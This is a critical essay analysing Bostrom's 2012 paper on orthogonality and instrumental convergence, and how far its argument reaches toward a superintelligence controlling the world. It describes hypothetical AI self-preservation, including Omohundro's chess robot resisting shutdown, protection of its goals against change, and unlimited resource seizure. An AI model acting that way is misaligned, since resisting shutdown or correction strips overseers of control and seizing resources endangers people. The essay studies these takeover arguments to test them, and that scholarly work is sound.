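# From Convergent Instrumental Goals to Unopposed World Control in Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012)

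## The paper and the ideas it starts from

*The Superintelligent Will* is a philosophy paper by Nick Bostrom about how a machine far more intelligent than any human would behave. It appeared in May 2012 in the journal *Minds and Machines* (volume 22, number 2, pages 71 to 85). Bostrom was then a professor at Oxford and director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre he led from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. The paper sets out two theses, one about which goals an intelligent machine could have and the other about which steps it would probably take towards them. Bostrom writes in the abstract that he argues for both only "briefly".

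Bostrom wants to predict something useful about what a superintelligence would do, even if nobody knows what it ultimately wants. He thinks intuition is a poor guide because people read human motives into things that lack them. He borrows an illustration from a 2008 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, about pulp-magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a human woman, as if any creature would find her attractive. An artificial mind could be much stranger than the alien, which at least evolved and so presumably cares about food and injury.

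### Goals and intelligence

The argument rests on a distinction between final and instrumental goals that Bostrom largely takes for granted. Häggström (2021) explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Suppose a woman is learning to drive so that she can visit her father, who lives in a village with no bus. Seeing her father is the final goal, and the lessons and the licence are instrumental goals, or subgoals. If a bus route opened, she might well give up the lessons, but her final goal would be the same. Her neighbour might be taking the same lessons because he wants to spend his summers in the mountains. Bostrom's second thesis generalises the fact that people with quite different final goals can want the same means.

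Bostrom uses "intelligence" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent can have a great deal of this skill and still want absurd things. His example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares normally about his own future pains and pleasures but is indifferent to those that fall on a future Tuesday. When he plans ahead, this man prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and needs only the weaker point that the man is not necessarily unintelligent, since he could be very good at planning, including scheduling all his painful operations for Tuesdays.

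"The Superintelligent Will" (2012) defines a superintelligence as an agent that is far better at instrumental reasoning than any human. The definition covers only how well the agent reasons, and leaves open whether good enough reasoning would lead to having factories, money or weapons.

### The orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A superintelligence might care only about calculating more decimals of pi or making as many paperclips as possible, and its intelligence would not by itself lead it to want anything better.

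Bostrom means this as a claim about what is logically possible, with some weak constraints. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. He draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, no amount of knowledge can by itself give an agent a goal. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume, because he says it would be enough if an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override whatever motives its beliefs produced. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe,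 some as impractical theoretical constructions and some as physically possible systems.

Bostrom says, without argument, that an AI with a simple goal such as counting grains of sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is more doubtful now than it may have looked in 2012. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) emphasises that the texts on which AI systems train express a great diversity of human goals and values, and criticises the habit of picturing an intelligent agent as a unitary optimiser with one overriding goal. Training on such texts does not guarantee that a system shares the values in them, but it does make the single-minded paperclip maker look less like the default product. The orthogonality thesis can still hold, because it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

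Another objection, made by Müller and Cannon (2021) in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, is that the usual case for AI as a threat to human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. On their account, the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control assumes a mind like ours but more capable in every respect, including the ability to ask whether its goals are worth having, while the claim that any intelligence can go with any goal assumes a planner that never questions its goals. This charge of equivocation mostly doesn't apply to the 2012 paper, where Bostrom keeps to the second, instrumental sense. The broader definition that Müller and Cannon quote, on which a superintelligence outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

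The complaint still raises the real question of why a very intelligent agent would not reason its way out of a silly goal. Häggström answers that an agent has to judge its goals by some standard, and the standard it has is the goal it already holds. A paperclip maximiser that considers switching to preserving ecosystems will pick the goal that leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be its current one. This answer works for an agent whose goal is definite enough to serve as a standard. Häggström allows that humans may not have final goals, in which case they are not agents of this sort, and an AI might not be one either.

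If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine's intelligence is no clue to its goals, so knowing that it is superintelligent isn't enough to predict its behaviour. Bostrom suggests that the machine's origins may help. If competent designers gave it a stable goal, it will pursue that goal. If engineers made it by copying a human brain in detail, it may inherit the person's motives, though the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. Bostrom also wants a method that works with almost no information of this kind, so he develops a second thesis about what an agent would have reason to do under nearly any final goal. He thinks this method works better for smarter agents, because they are more likely to recognise the reasons they really have.

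### The instrumental convergence thesis

In his formal statement, Bostrom claims that there are several "instrumental values" (instrumental goals, in the terms used above) whose attainment would increase the chances that an agent realises its goal, "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He takes this to imply that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

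Bostrom calls a subgoal convergent if it is useful for a wide range of goals and in a wide range of situations, though readers tend to forget the situations. A convergent subgoal can still be worthless to a particular agent in its situation, just as a driving licence is useful to people with all sorts of aims but of little use to most of them if they live in the middle of a city with a good underground. Bostrom's own example is an agent with access to reliable expert advice, which may have little need for knowledge of its own. So using the thesis to predict what an agent will pursue requires some facts about its circumstances as well as its intelligence. Bostrom may have wanted to make this plainer later, since the rewording in his 2014 book, quoted by the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), ends with "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents".

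The phrase "likely to be pursued" forecasts what agents will do, which is a different claim from saying that something would help them reach their goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the forecast Goal Pursuit, and points out that Bostrom asserts the first and infers the second from it. Bostrom supports this inference mainly by arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals. This addresses agents that fail to notice a useful step, but not agents that notice it and decline because it takes too much effort or too many resources, or because it would damage something else they care about. The last of these reasons cannot arise in Bostrom's formal statement, which refers to "the agent's goal" in the singular, because it requires an agent with more than one goal.

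The paper also contains looser versions of the same thesis. According to the abstract, agents with any of a wide range of final goals "will pursue" similar intermediate ones. The sentence leading up to the formal statement describes the subgoals as likely for "almost any intelligent agent", but the formal statement has only "many". It is much easier to draw a conclusion about what one particular superintelligence would do from "almost any" than from "many". The argument should be held to the formal wording, since Bostrom sets it apart and labels it as his thesis.

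Bostrom does not say how wide a "wide range" of final goals is. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a way to make the idea precise. Tarsney represents an agent's final goals by a utility function *u*, which gives every possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and assumes that the agent always chooses to maximise the expected value of *u*. He then supposes that *u* is picked at random, without favouring any outcome in advance or ruling out any region of possible functions. Informally, a goal *g* is convergent if an agent with a randomly picked *u* is more likely than not to pursue *g*. The random choice represents ignorance about what the agent wants, not an estimate of the goals engineers would actually give a machine, so the more someone knows about how a system was developed, the less weight they should give to such a result.

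Bostrom sorts the convergent subgoals into five categories. The first is self-preservation. An agent can usually do more for a goal that lies in the future if it still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. The second is goal-content integrity, which means keeping its final goals unchanged, because an agent will keep working for its present goals only if it still has them. The third is cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning and information tend to produce better decisions, whatever the agent's goals are. The fourth is technological perfection, the search for more efficient ways to turn inputs into things the agent values. The fifth is resource acquisition, which covers matter, energy, space, time and computing power.

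### What Bostrom took from Omohundro

Most of this list was in circulation before 2012. In a footnote, Bostrom credits two "pioneering papers" by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and also refers readers to a 2010 paper by David Chalmers on the prospect of runaway machine intelligence. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The other paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), lists four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

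Omohundro's favourite illustration is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, he predicts that the robot will resist any attempt to turn it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. He also expects it to try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, even though its goal isn't malicious.

Bostrom's categories match these drives closely. Self-preservation and resource acquisition appear in both lists under nearly the same names. Goal-content integrity is Omohundro's point that a system will protect its utility function, cognitive enhancement is close to his drive towards self-improvement, and technological perfection overlaps with efficiency. Omohundro also mentions three odd cases in which a system might alter its own goals: when the goal is about the content of its own goals, when storing the goal takes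 a lot of space, and when a visible commitment to retaliate would deter an attacker. Bostrom has a counterpart to each of these exceptions. Häggström therefore calls the combined view, including orthogonality, the Omohundro-Bostrom theory of AI goals.

Omohundro and Bostrom differ on how consistent such an agent would become. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove their own inconsistencies, when the effort is worthwhile, until they behave like the rational agents of economic theory. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and use up its resources, so it has good reason to fix its preferences. Bostrom is less convinced that this holds in general. An agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it refuses to bet or never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and correcting the beliefs takes effort.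 His thesis therefore does not need Omohundro's claim that nearly all powerful systems converge on one architecture.

Bostrom also rejected the word "drive". He granted that it is short and evocative, but objected that it suggests a psychological pull that willpower can sometimes resist. Most people in modern societies have good reason to fill out a tax return, because trouble with the authorities would interfere with many of their other goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. Omohundro kept the word in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), arguing that people and animals also act on their drives unless something explicitly contradicts them.

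The difference between a drive and an instrumental goal matters because a drive, like hunger, would stay with an agent in every situation, while an instrumental goal lasts only as long as it helps the agent achieve its final goals. Anyone who attributes an instrumental goal to a superintelligence therefore has to check that it would still help in each new situation.

Neither Bostrom's five categories nor Omohundro's drives include world control, and Tarsney observes that the concept of power plays little explicit role in either man's early work on the subject. Yet a few pages after stating his thesis, Bostrom describes a superintelligence without significant rivals, whose self-copying probes spread in all directions at some fraction of the speed of light. How does a claim about subgoals useful to many agents in many situations lead to a picture of one agent controlling everything it can reach?

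## Why almost any goal favours better technology and more resources

Bostrom bases his picture of a colonised universe on the last two subgoals on his list, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He makes the argument in about three pages and puts several of the important steps in footnotes.

### Better technology, and better for whom

An agent may want to use almost any kind of input more efficiently. For software, the input might be its hardware and the output its own thinking, so a faster algorithm counts as better technology. An agent that has to build things would value engineering that lets it make more kinds of structure, more quickly and reliably, from less material and energy. The final goal hardly matters, since a more efficient way of making steel is useful to someone who wants paperclips or hospitals.

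The agent has to weigh these gains against the resources and effort needed to get the technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has. A baker might sensibly turn down an oven that works twice as fast if she would have to rewire the shop for it and already bakes all the bread her customers will buy.

Bostrom's example is the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms. They expected the looms to make their skills obsolete, and Bostrom thinks they may have had good instrumental reasons to resist, even though the looms produced cloth more efficiently and so were better if the valued output was cloth. He concludes that technological perfection is widely convergent only in a special sense, which requires considering a technology in its social setting and weighing its benefits and drawbacks by a particular agent's final values.

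This qualification makes the claim easier to defend but much less informative. If "better" means better for this agent once all drawbacks are counted, it is close to a truism that the agent has a reason to want better technology. The substantive claim is that certain specific technologies would be better in this sense for agents with nearly any goal. Bostrom suggests two for a superintelligent singleton, an agent with no significant rivals or opposition. One is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs itself and builds copies of itself from whatever material it finds. The other is molecular nanotechnology, or some still more capable way of manufacturing things. The looms threatened the weavers because other people would own them. Nobody else's invention can ruin a singleton, so the most familiar reason for opposing a new technology doesn't apply to it.

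Even a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped, and Bostrom gives five reasons in a footnote. It may foresee no use for the technology. Development may take more resources than the benefits justify, perhaps because the singleton discounts the future so heavily that few investments look worthwhile. One of its final values may rule out a line of research. It may doubt its own stability, as a world government might avoid inventions that would help rebels, or easily made weapons that would be in circulation if the government collapsed. Or it may have made a commitment not to develop the technology that remains binding even after it becomes inconvenient. Bostrom adds that a singleton lacks one common reason for developing technology, because it has no rivals to race against.

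The doubt about stability also applies to the probes. A machine that can settle a distant galaxy can also found a rival power there. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a speculative essay whose author disclaims any expertise in physics, lists keeping to instructions from home as a design requirement for probes, but sets this problem aside to concentrate on the engineering. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) treat the danger of rivals as a reason to expand first. Nobody could ever catch a dissident group that fled fast enough, because the expansion of the universe would carry it out of range. A dominant power that feared this would have a reason to fill space with "police probes" before any dissidents left. But the police probes would have to be more reliable than the dissidents, and a singleton that couldn't trust its own distant copies would only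 be creating more potential rivals.

### Wanting more with nobody to impress

People usually seek far more resources than they need to stay alive. Bostrom attributes some of this to comfort and much of it to social concerns such as status, mates and influence, though some people want money for altruistic projects or for expensive aims unrelated to other people. He calls it "entirely unwarranted" to infer from this that a machine outside any competitive society would stop acquiring resources once it had enough computing power to run its mind and perhaps some virtual reality.

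Humans accumulate much of what they own for status, but an agent that doesn't care about status can still want more resources. A castaway building a boat has a reason to collect timber even though nobody will admire her for it. What she can use depends on what she can make, so iron ore is no use to her if she has only stone tools. Bostrom argues that mature technology would remove this limit, so that space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) could serve almost any goal. Extra computers could run the superintelligence faster and for longer, or simulate whole civilisations. Extra matter could become living things, backup systems or defences. He thinks such projects could easily take more than one planet's worth of material.

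This shows that an agent with almost any goal could find a use for another planet. Whether the planet would be worth acquiring depends on how much effort and material that would take, and Bostrom next argues that the amount would fall to almost nothing.

### The cost of a single probe

A von Neumann probe lands, mines, and builds copies of itself that travel on and do the same. Bostrom therefore says that such probes could gradually colonise a large portion of the observable universe for the "one-off cost" of the first successful one, assuming no intelligent life already lives there. He argues that this low cost could make expansion worthwhile even if the extra resources were of only marginal value.

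Armstrong and Sandberg worked out what such a programme might involve. They assume that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything in nature and automate any task, so their plan leaves open whether a superintelligence would have the technology. In the plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn about half of it into a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. Each new collector powers more mining, so the planet is gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

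The swarm then powers launchers that fire probes directly at other galaxies. The replicating part of each probe, which has to arrive and start building, weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach 4.13 billion galaxies. They allow 40 probes per galaxy at this speed because a collision with a speck of dust can destroy one. Of the four designs they compare, the one that needs the most energy would use the swarm's output for six hours. If the replicating part weighed 500 tonnes, which they take as a reasonable upper limit, the same design would use the swarm's output for 11,400 years.

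These figures support Bostrom's view that colonisation would take relatively few resources, with some reservations. Six hours of the Sun's output is a small amount only for a civilisation that has already built a swarm of solar collectors. The estimate is also very sensitive to dust, because the number of probes needed per galaxy grows exponentially with the density of dangerous particles. With ten times as much dust, the roughly 31 probes that Armstrong and Sandberg calculate for the farthest galaxies (they round up to 40) would become more than 700 trillion. They concede that it would then be hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* assumes heavier, shielded probes of about 50 tonnes, with 100 to 1,000 launched at each galaxy, and estimates the energy needed at about 0.1 percent of the Sun's output over a few thousand years. This equals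 a few years of the Sun's entire output, which is thousands of times more than six hours but still a small part of what such a civilisation would have.

"A large portion of the observable universe" seems to overstate how much could be reached. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the observable universe contains about 170 billion bright galaxies. By that estimate, even their fastest probes would reach only about 2.4 percent of them, because the rest are receding too quickly.

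### Agents with small ambitions

Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that ultimately cares only about what happens in some small volume of space, such as its home planet, would have instrumental reasons to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos. It could build computers elsewhere to work out better ways of using the resources at home, and it could surround the planet with ever stronger defences. Each addition would help less than the one before, but acquiring resources would also keep getting easier, so the process "might well continue indefinitely".

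The example works for nearby stars but much less well for distant galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg explain that cosmic expansion eventually prevents widely separated regions from exchanging signals or spacecraft. By the time a probe reached a galaxy near the limit of its range, no message from there could ever reach home, so a computer there couldn't send back its results. A fortress there wouldn't help protect the home planet, since an enemy starting from that galaxy couldn't reach it either. So the agent has reason to take over a very large region, but not everything its probes could reach.

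The purpose of the defences is also unclear. If the universe has no other intelligent life and the agent faces no opposition, the remaining dangers are natural ones such as supernovas and gamma-ray bursts. If the agent is guarding against undiscovered aliens, it doubts the assumption that let it expand with so few resources.

Bostrom's other example, in a footnote, is an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or a clip may not meet the specification. The agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks whatever action gives the best average result weighted by probability, so it keeps checking and gathers more resources to make further checks possible.

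Suppose the agent assigns a value of 1 to having 32 good paperclips and 0 to anything else. After building them, it is 99 percent sure of success, and each check lets it find and correct nine-tenths of any remaining errors. The first check raises its confidence to 99.9 percent, a gain of 0.009. The next adds 0.0009, and the one after that 0.00009. The gains never reach zero, so if checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it never stops. But if each check also reduces value by even a millionth of a unit, the fifth check would gain only 0.0000009, which is less than the reduction. The agent therefore stops after four checks and doesn't use the rest of the solar system for more.

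Bostrom states this condition himself, writing that such an agent "could" pursue unlimited resources if doing so had no relevant cost to it. A cost is relevant only if it lowers the agent's chance of having 32 paperclips, for instance because a test might bend one, or because the search for more resources might provoke somebody into smashing them all. Wasted energy or a ruined ecosystem would not count, because the agent is indifferent to both. An agent with no opponents can ignore the danger of retaliation, but most agents couldn't, and even a very small risk of it would outweigh the benefit of counting the paperclips a fifth time.

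### Returns that arrive late

Bostrom argues in a footnote that impatience need not bring an agent's expansion to an end. Suppose an agent discounts the future exponentially, so that it values a resource less the longer it has to wait. Its territory cannot grow exponentially for ever, because nothing travels faster than light, so distant future gains will eventually be worth very little to it now. Further expansion can still be worth the effort, because discounting shrinks future costs along with future gains.

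Say a probe uses resources worth 1 unit and yields 1,000, and the agent discounts at 5 percent a year. Over 100 years, this divides any value by about 131. For a probe launched a century from now, the resources are therefore worth about 0.0076 today and the yield about 7.6. Discounting shrinks both by the same factor, so the yield is still 1,000 times the resources used. If the launch is worthwhile this year, it will also be worthwhile in a century or in a hundred million years.

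The calculation treats the resources used and the resources gained as if they came at the same moment. Bostrom allows for the delay with the words "modulo a constant factor", but that factor can determine whether a launch is worthwhile. If the 1,000 units arrive 50 years after launch, they are worth about 87 at the time of launch, still far more than the one unit used. At a delay of about 142 years they are worth 1, and the agent breaks even. At 200 years they are worth less than 0.06, so the launch is a net loss whenever it happens. The footnote shows that an impatient agent never has to give up a worthwhile kind of expedition, but not that any expedition is worthwhile. Bostrom himself lists a very high discount rate among the reasons a singleton might not invest in a technology.

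A footnote in "The Superintelligent Will" describes how space probes would bring in resources at an uneven rate. If matter were evenly spread, the rate would be proportional to the square of the time elapsed, because the probes would fill a sphere whose radius grows at a steady speed. The Milky Way is roughly a disc, so the rate while the probes fill it would be closer to proportional to the time itself. The rate would also spike as the probes reached nearby planets, stars and galaxies. It would eventually drop to zero, as the accelerating expansion of the universe put everything else out of reach.

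Spurts of expansion are separated by long waits. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe would need at least 2.5 million years to reach it. Even a discount rate of 0.001 percent a year would divide the present value of the galaxy's resources by about 70 billion over that time. At 5 percent, no galaxy could hold enough resources to justify the wait. Only an agent that discounts the future hardly at all would therefore expand to the cosmic limit.

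### A model in which the agent takes what it can use

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to express this kind of reasoning mathematically. They divide the universe into *n* regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent allots some of its resources to each region, which determines the actions it can take there. An action changes the region's state and may use up or produce resources. The model can easily include space travel by specifying that the agent's actions have no effect in a remote region until it has spent the resources needed to get there.

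After a finite number of steps the agent halts, and only the final states count. If region *i* ends in state *s*ᵢ, the agent's total utility is

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ).

The agent chooses whichever feasible strategy makes *U* largest. It is indifferent to a region if *U*ᵢ has the same value for every state of that region. The model has no discounting, so a strategy that takes a million steps is as good as one that takes ten.

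The main idea in the proofs is what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch. This is a series of actions within one region that, at every step, returns at least the resources the agent put in, and at some step returns more. They give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

Their first theorem concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. If the region contains a cheap lunch that doesn't interfere with some best strategy, then at least one best strategy takes resources from it, though others may not. The second theorem gives a condition under which every best strategy does so. For example, the condition holds if the agent could achieve a utility of at most 100 elsewhere without the region's resources, and a cheap lunch in the region would let it achieve 130. A third theorem extends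 this to an agent that cares somewhat about the region. If the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most 20 to the agent, the extra 30 outweighs it, and every best strategy still takes resources from the region. If the difference could be worth 40, the theorem doesn't apply.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example, the Bit Universe, to support the stronger claim that an agent strips a region bare rather than just taking something from it. Every region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit anywhere, which ruins that bit for good and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to flip a bit. The agent burns every bit, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about, as long as the other regions start with enough 0s to be worth changing.

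They use the model to answer the suggestion that space is so rich in resources that a powerful machine would leave people alone. They argue that abundance elsewhere wouldn't protect people, because the agent can take those resources and the Earth's as well. It will pass over the Earth only if stripping it would use more resources than it gains, and each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. This is a good reply, but it also implies that people would be safe if they could make the agent use more resources to strip the Earth than it would gain.

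In the model they can't do that by choice, because only the agent makes choices. People can appear only as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions. A modeller could specify a region where every attempt at mining ends in a loss. That region would contain no "cheap lunch", so the theorems would not apply to it. But its occupants could not plan, bargain or ally with a neighbouring region. They could not raid the agent's reserves either, because resources that the agent has not allotted to any region carry over untouched to the next step. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge part of this. They say the model handles other agents only if the main agent has some general way of predicting the results of its actions. They expect the main agent to prefer trade to seizure when trade yields more, which might be the case if it were not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

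Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, doubts that the theorems add much. He finds it unsurprising that an agent indifferent to humanity would treat us badly, and compares this to how he grinds coffee beans every morning without thinking about their welfare. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves expect the theorems to seem trivial to readers who already find the informal argument obvious. Thorstad also points out that the weight the agent gives to each region comes from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers. If they gave the human region a large weight, the agent would move resources into it.

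Benson-Tilsen and Soares have the stronger argument about weights. In the Bit Universe, the agent changes even a region it values highly, setting the bits there to 1 whatever the inhabitants would have preferred. A large weight therefore helps the inhabitants only if the agent values the right things about their region. Tarsney cautions more generally that the result depends on substantial assumptions about the environment, such as separate regions and fixed rules for how resources produce more resources, so it gives only limited support to a thesis about "a wide range of situations".

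### Cheap expansion and an empty universe

An agent can have good reason to want better technology and more resources even if space travel is difficult and other civilizations already occupy space. Steel and faster algorithms, for example, are useful in a crowded world too. But these reasons support acquiring more only while each additional unit is worth more than what the agent gives up to get it.

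Bostrom's case for "unlimited resource acquisition" depends on each additional unit of resources taking very little effort and material to acquire. An agent whose goals concern only its home planet gains so little from each additional star that a moderate expense of resources would stop it from expanding. Almost any expense would stop an agent that wants more resources only to recount its paperclips. The argument about discounting assumes that a probe launched in the distant future will find as good a return as one launched today, which it won't if another agent has already taken the resources. The theorems apply only where resources are easy to acquire, and they assume that no other agents are making plans.

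Bostrom admits much of this. After describing the expanding sphere of probes, he says that agents without the technology to expand using few resources may often find expansion not worthwhile. He adds that the same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power, and that a late starter may find that others have already taken all the resources.

It is also awkward to assume both that expanding into space takes few resources and that space is empty of other civilisations. Armstrong and Sandberg made their calculations to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when they have had so much time and space to appear. By their figures, civilisations in as many as 388 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out five billion years ago at 99 percent of the speed of light. The easier expansion is, the harder it is to explain why nobody seems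 to have done it. Perhaps we are the first, which would fit Bostrom's assumption, but Armstrong and Sandberg also mention that quiet probes may already be here.

The agent would start on Earth, where the mines and factories needed to produce the first probe belong to people. Omohundro predicted that systems in this situation would be motivated to take what others hold by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The agent in Bostrom's account of resource acquisition doesn't have to do any of these things, because it is already a singleton when it launches the probes.

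## The singleton and where it enters the argument

Bostrom had been using "singleton" for about ten years when he wrote "The Superintelligent Will", and he originally meant something much broader than a machine without rivals. His 2012 argument for unlimited expansion is about a superintelligent singleton. How far that argument applies to superintelligence in general depends on what a singleton is and how an agent would become one.

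### A world order and an agent

*What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note by Bostrom that appeared in a philosophy journal in 2006, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy. It could also control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

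Bostrom's examples of singletons in this sense include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers give each other preferential treatment. A friendly superintelligent machine would also count if it were so powerful that nothing could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. It might go almost unnoticed in daily life and do little except guarantee security. A world government would not count if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach of Earth.

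Bostrom wanted one word for all these arrangements because each could solve problems that require everyone to cooperate, such as ending arms races. He also thought a singleton could prevent a race to colonise space in which the competitors used up the resources they were racing for. In the 2012 paper the singleton is the agent that expands into space, although in 2005 Bostrom saw it partly as a way to restrain that expansion.

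In "The Superintelligent Will", Bostrom defines a superintelligent singleton as a superintelligence that has no significant rivals or opposition and is "thus in a position to determine global policy unilaterally". This is one type of singleton, and Bostrom also keeps the broader idea. One footnote cites the earlier note, and another uses a world government worried about rebels as an example of a singleton. But the argument is only about a single agent with final goals of its own. This matters because a world republic whose citizens disagree about nearly everything might have no final goal from which anyone could derive subgoals.

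The definitions also differ in that the 2005 one requires a singleton to have the power to suppress challengers and control its domain, while the 2012 one requires only that it have no challengers. Bostrom then infers control from the lack of challengers ("thus"), but the inference doesn't always work. A superintelligence running on the last working computer of a dead planet would have no rivals, but without machinery to command, it couldn't determine policy for anyone. An agent without rivals today could also face them later. The only dentist in a small town has no competitors, but she may have no way to stop somebody from opening a second practice. Bostrom presumably assumes that his agent can act on the world and can keep new rivals from appearing. These are large assumptions, and they were easier to see in the older definition.

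### Four passages

Bostrom first mentions anything like world control in section 2.3, on cognitive enhancement, before he uses the word "singleton". He describes "special situations" in which better reasoning could enormously increase an agent's ability to achieve its goals. The agent would need fairly unbounded goals, roughly goals that more resources would always advance. It would also have to be in a position to become the first superintelligence and "thereby potentially obtain a decisive advantage", which would let it shape the accessible cosmos and the future of life from Earth as it preferred. Bostrom concludes that "at least in this special case" a rational agent would place a very high value on improving its own mind.

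This single, heavily qualified sentence is the paper's fullest description of an agent on its way to control, as opposed to one that already has it. Bostrom mentions the advantage to explain why an agent with a chance of getting it would want to be more intelligent, and he does not predict that any agent will get it.

Bostrom introduces the singleton in section 2.4 by defining it, and writes that "it seems" such an agent would have reason to perfect the technologies that would help it shape the world. He doesn't say that the first superintelligence of section 2.3 has become this singleton, though readers may well assume so, since an agent with a decisive advantage sounds much like one that can determine global policy.

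Bostrom openly states his assumption that the superintelligence has no rivals. In section 2.5, on resources, he starts from "a superintelligence not facing a competitive social world", which is nearly the same condition as being a singleton. A little later he assumes that the superintelligence's space probes will find no intelligent life on their way. He then concludes that an extremely wide range of final goals would give "a superintelligent singleton" the instrumental goal of unlimited resource acquisition.

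After this conclusion, Bostrom warns about competitors and then admits that strategic considerations complicate the reasons of superintelligences that are "uncertain of the non-existence of other powerful superintelligent agents". He writes that nobody yet fully understands these complications and that they may importantly qualify his examples. On a strict reading, the admission applies to most singletons as well, because an agent with no rivals may still be unsure that it has none. An agent that controlled the whole Earth could hardly be certain that the next galaxy was empty. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that a superintelligence may think it quite likely that it lives in a computer simulation and that another superintelligence is generating all its perceptions.

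In the Conclusion, Bostrom writes about "an agent" whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, make paperclips or count grains of sand, and he does not use the word "singleton". He thinks that such an agent would "in many situations" have a reason to gather physical resources without limit and, "if possible", to eliminate potential threats to itself or its goals. He notes in a footnote that human beings might be threats and are certainly resources.

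Perhaps Bostrom meant "in many situations" to imply the missing condition, since a situation without rivals is one of the many. But someone who reads only the Conclusion can't know this. "Many" also suggests that the situations are common, but his argument for unlimited acquisition covered only one rather unusual kind, in which an agent with mature technology has no competitors.

The agent in the Conclusion also seems to live among people who can still affect its plans. Bostrom imagines that someone might set up its situation so that promoting human welfare is its best way to get more decimals of pi. If it later expected more decimals from destroying the human species than from continuing to cooperate, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". This would be an odd description of a singleton, which could overrule people at any moment and would have little need to cooperate with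 them.

### The argument premise by premise

Bostrom never sets out an argument that a superintelligence would take control of the world. To build one from what he wrote, a reader needs four premises and a conclusion:

1. Convergence: better technology and more resources would help agents with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom argues for this.
2. Motive: a superintelligence would pursue technology and resources without limit, even if this meant taking control away from others. Bostrom argues for the unlimited pursuit, but only by a singleton. He asserts that many agents would have reason to eliminate threats. An argument that an agent would seek control over others is absent.
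3. Capability: superior reasoning would give the agent the technology and physical means to reshape the world. Bostrom asserts this as a possibility and stipulates the technology.
4. No rivals: no human group or other AI could stop the agent or hold the resources first. Bostrom stipulates this in sections 2.4 and 2.5 and leaves it out of the Conclusion.
5. Control: therefore, a superintelligence would come to control the world. Bostrom does not draw this conclusion, so it is absent from the paper.

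The motive premise has a mixed status because the resources in section 2.5 belong to nobody. A good argument that an agent would mine an empty solar system doesn't show that it would take resources from people. Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would probably pursue certain subgoals so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. An argument for world control needs a claim about this strong, but the 2012 formulation of the convergence thesis does not specify how far agents would pursue their subgoals.

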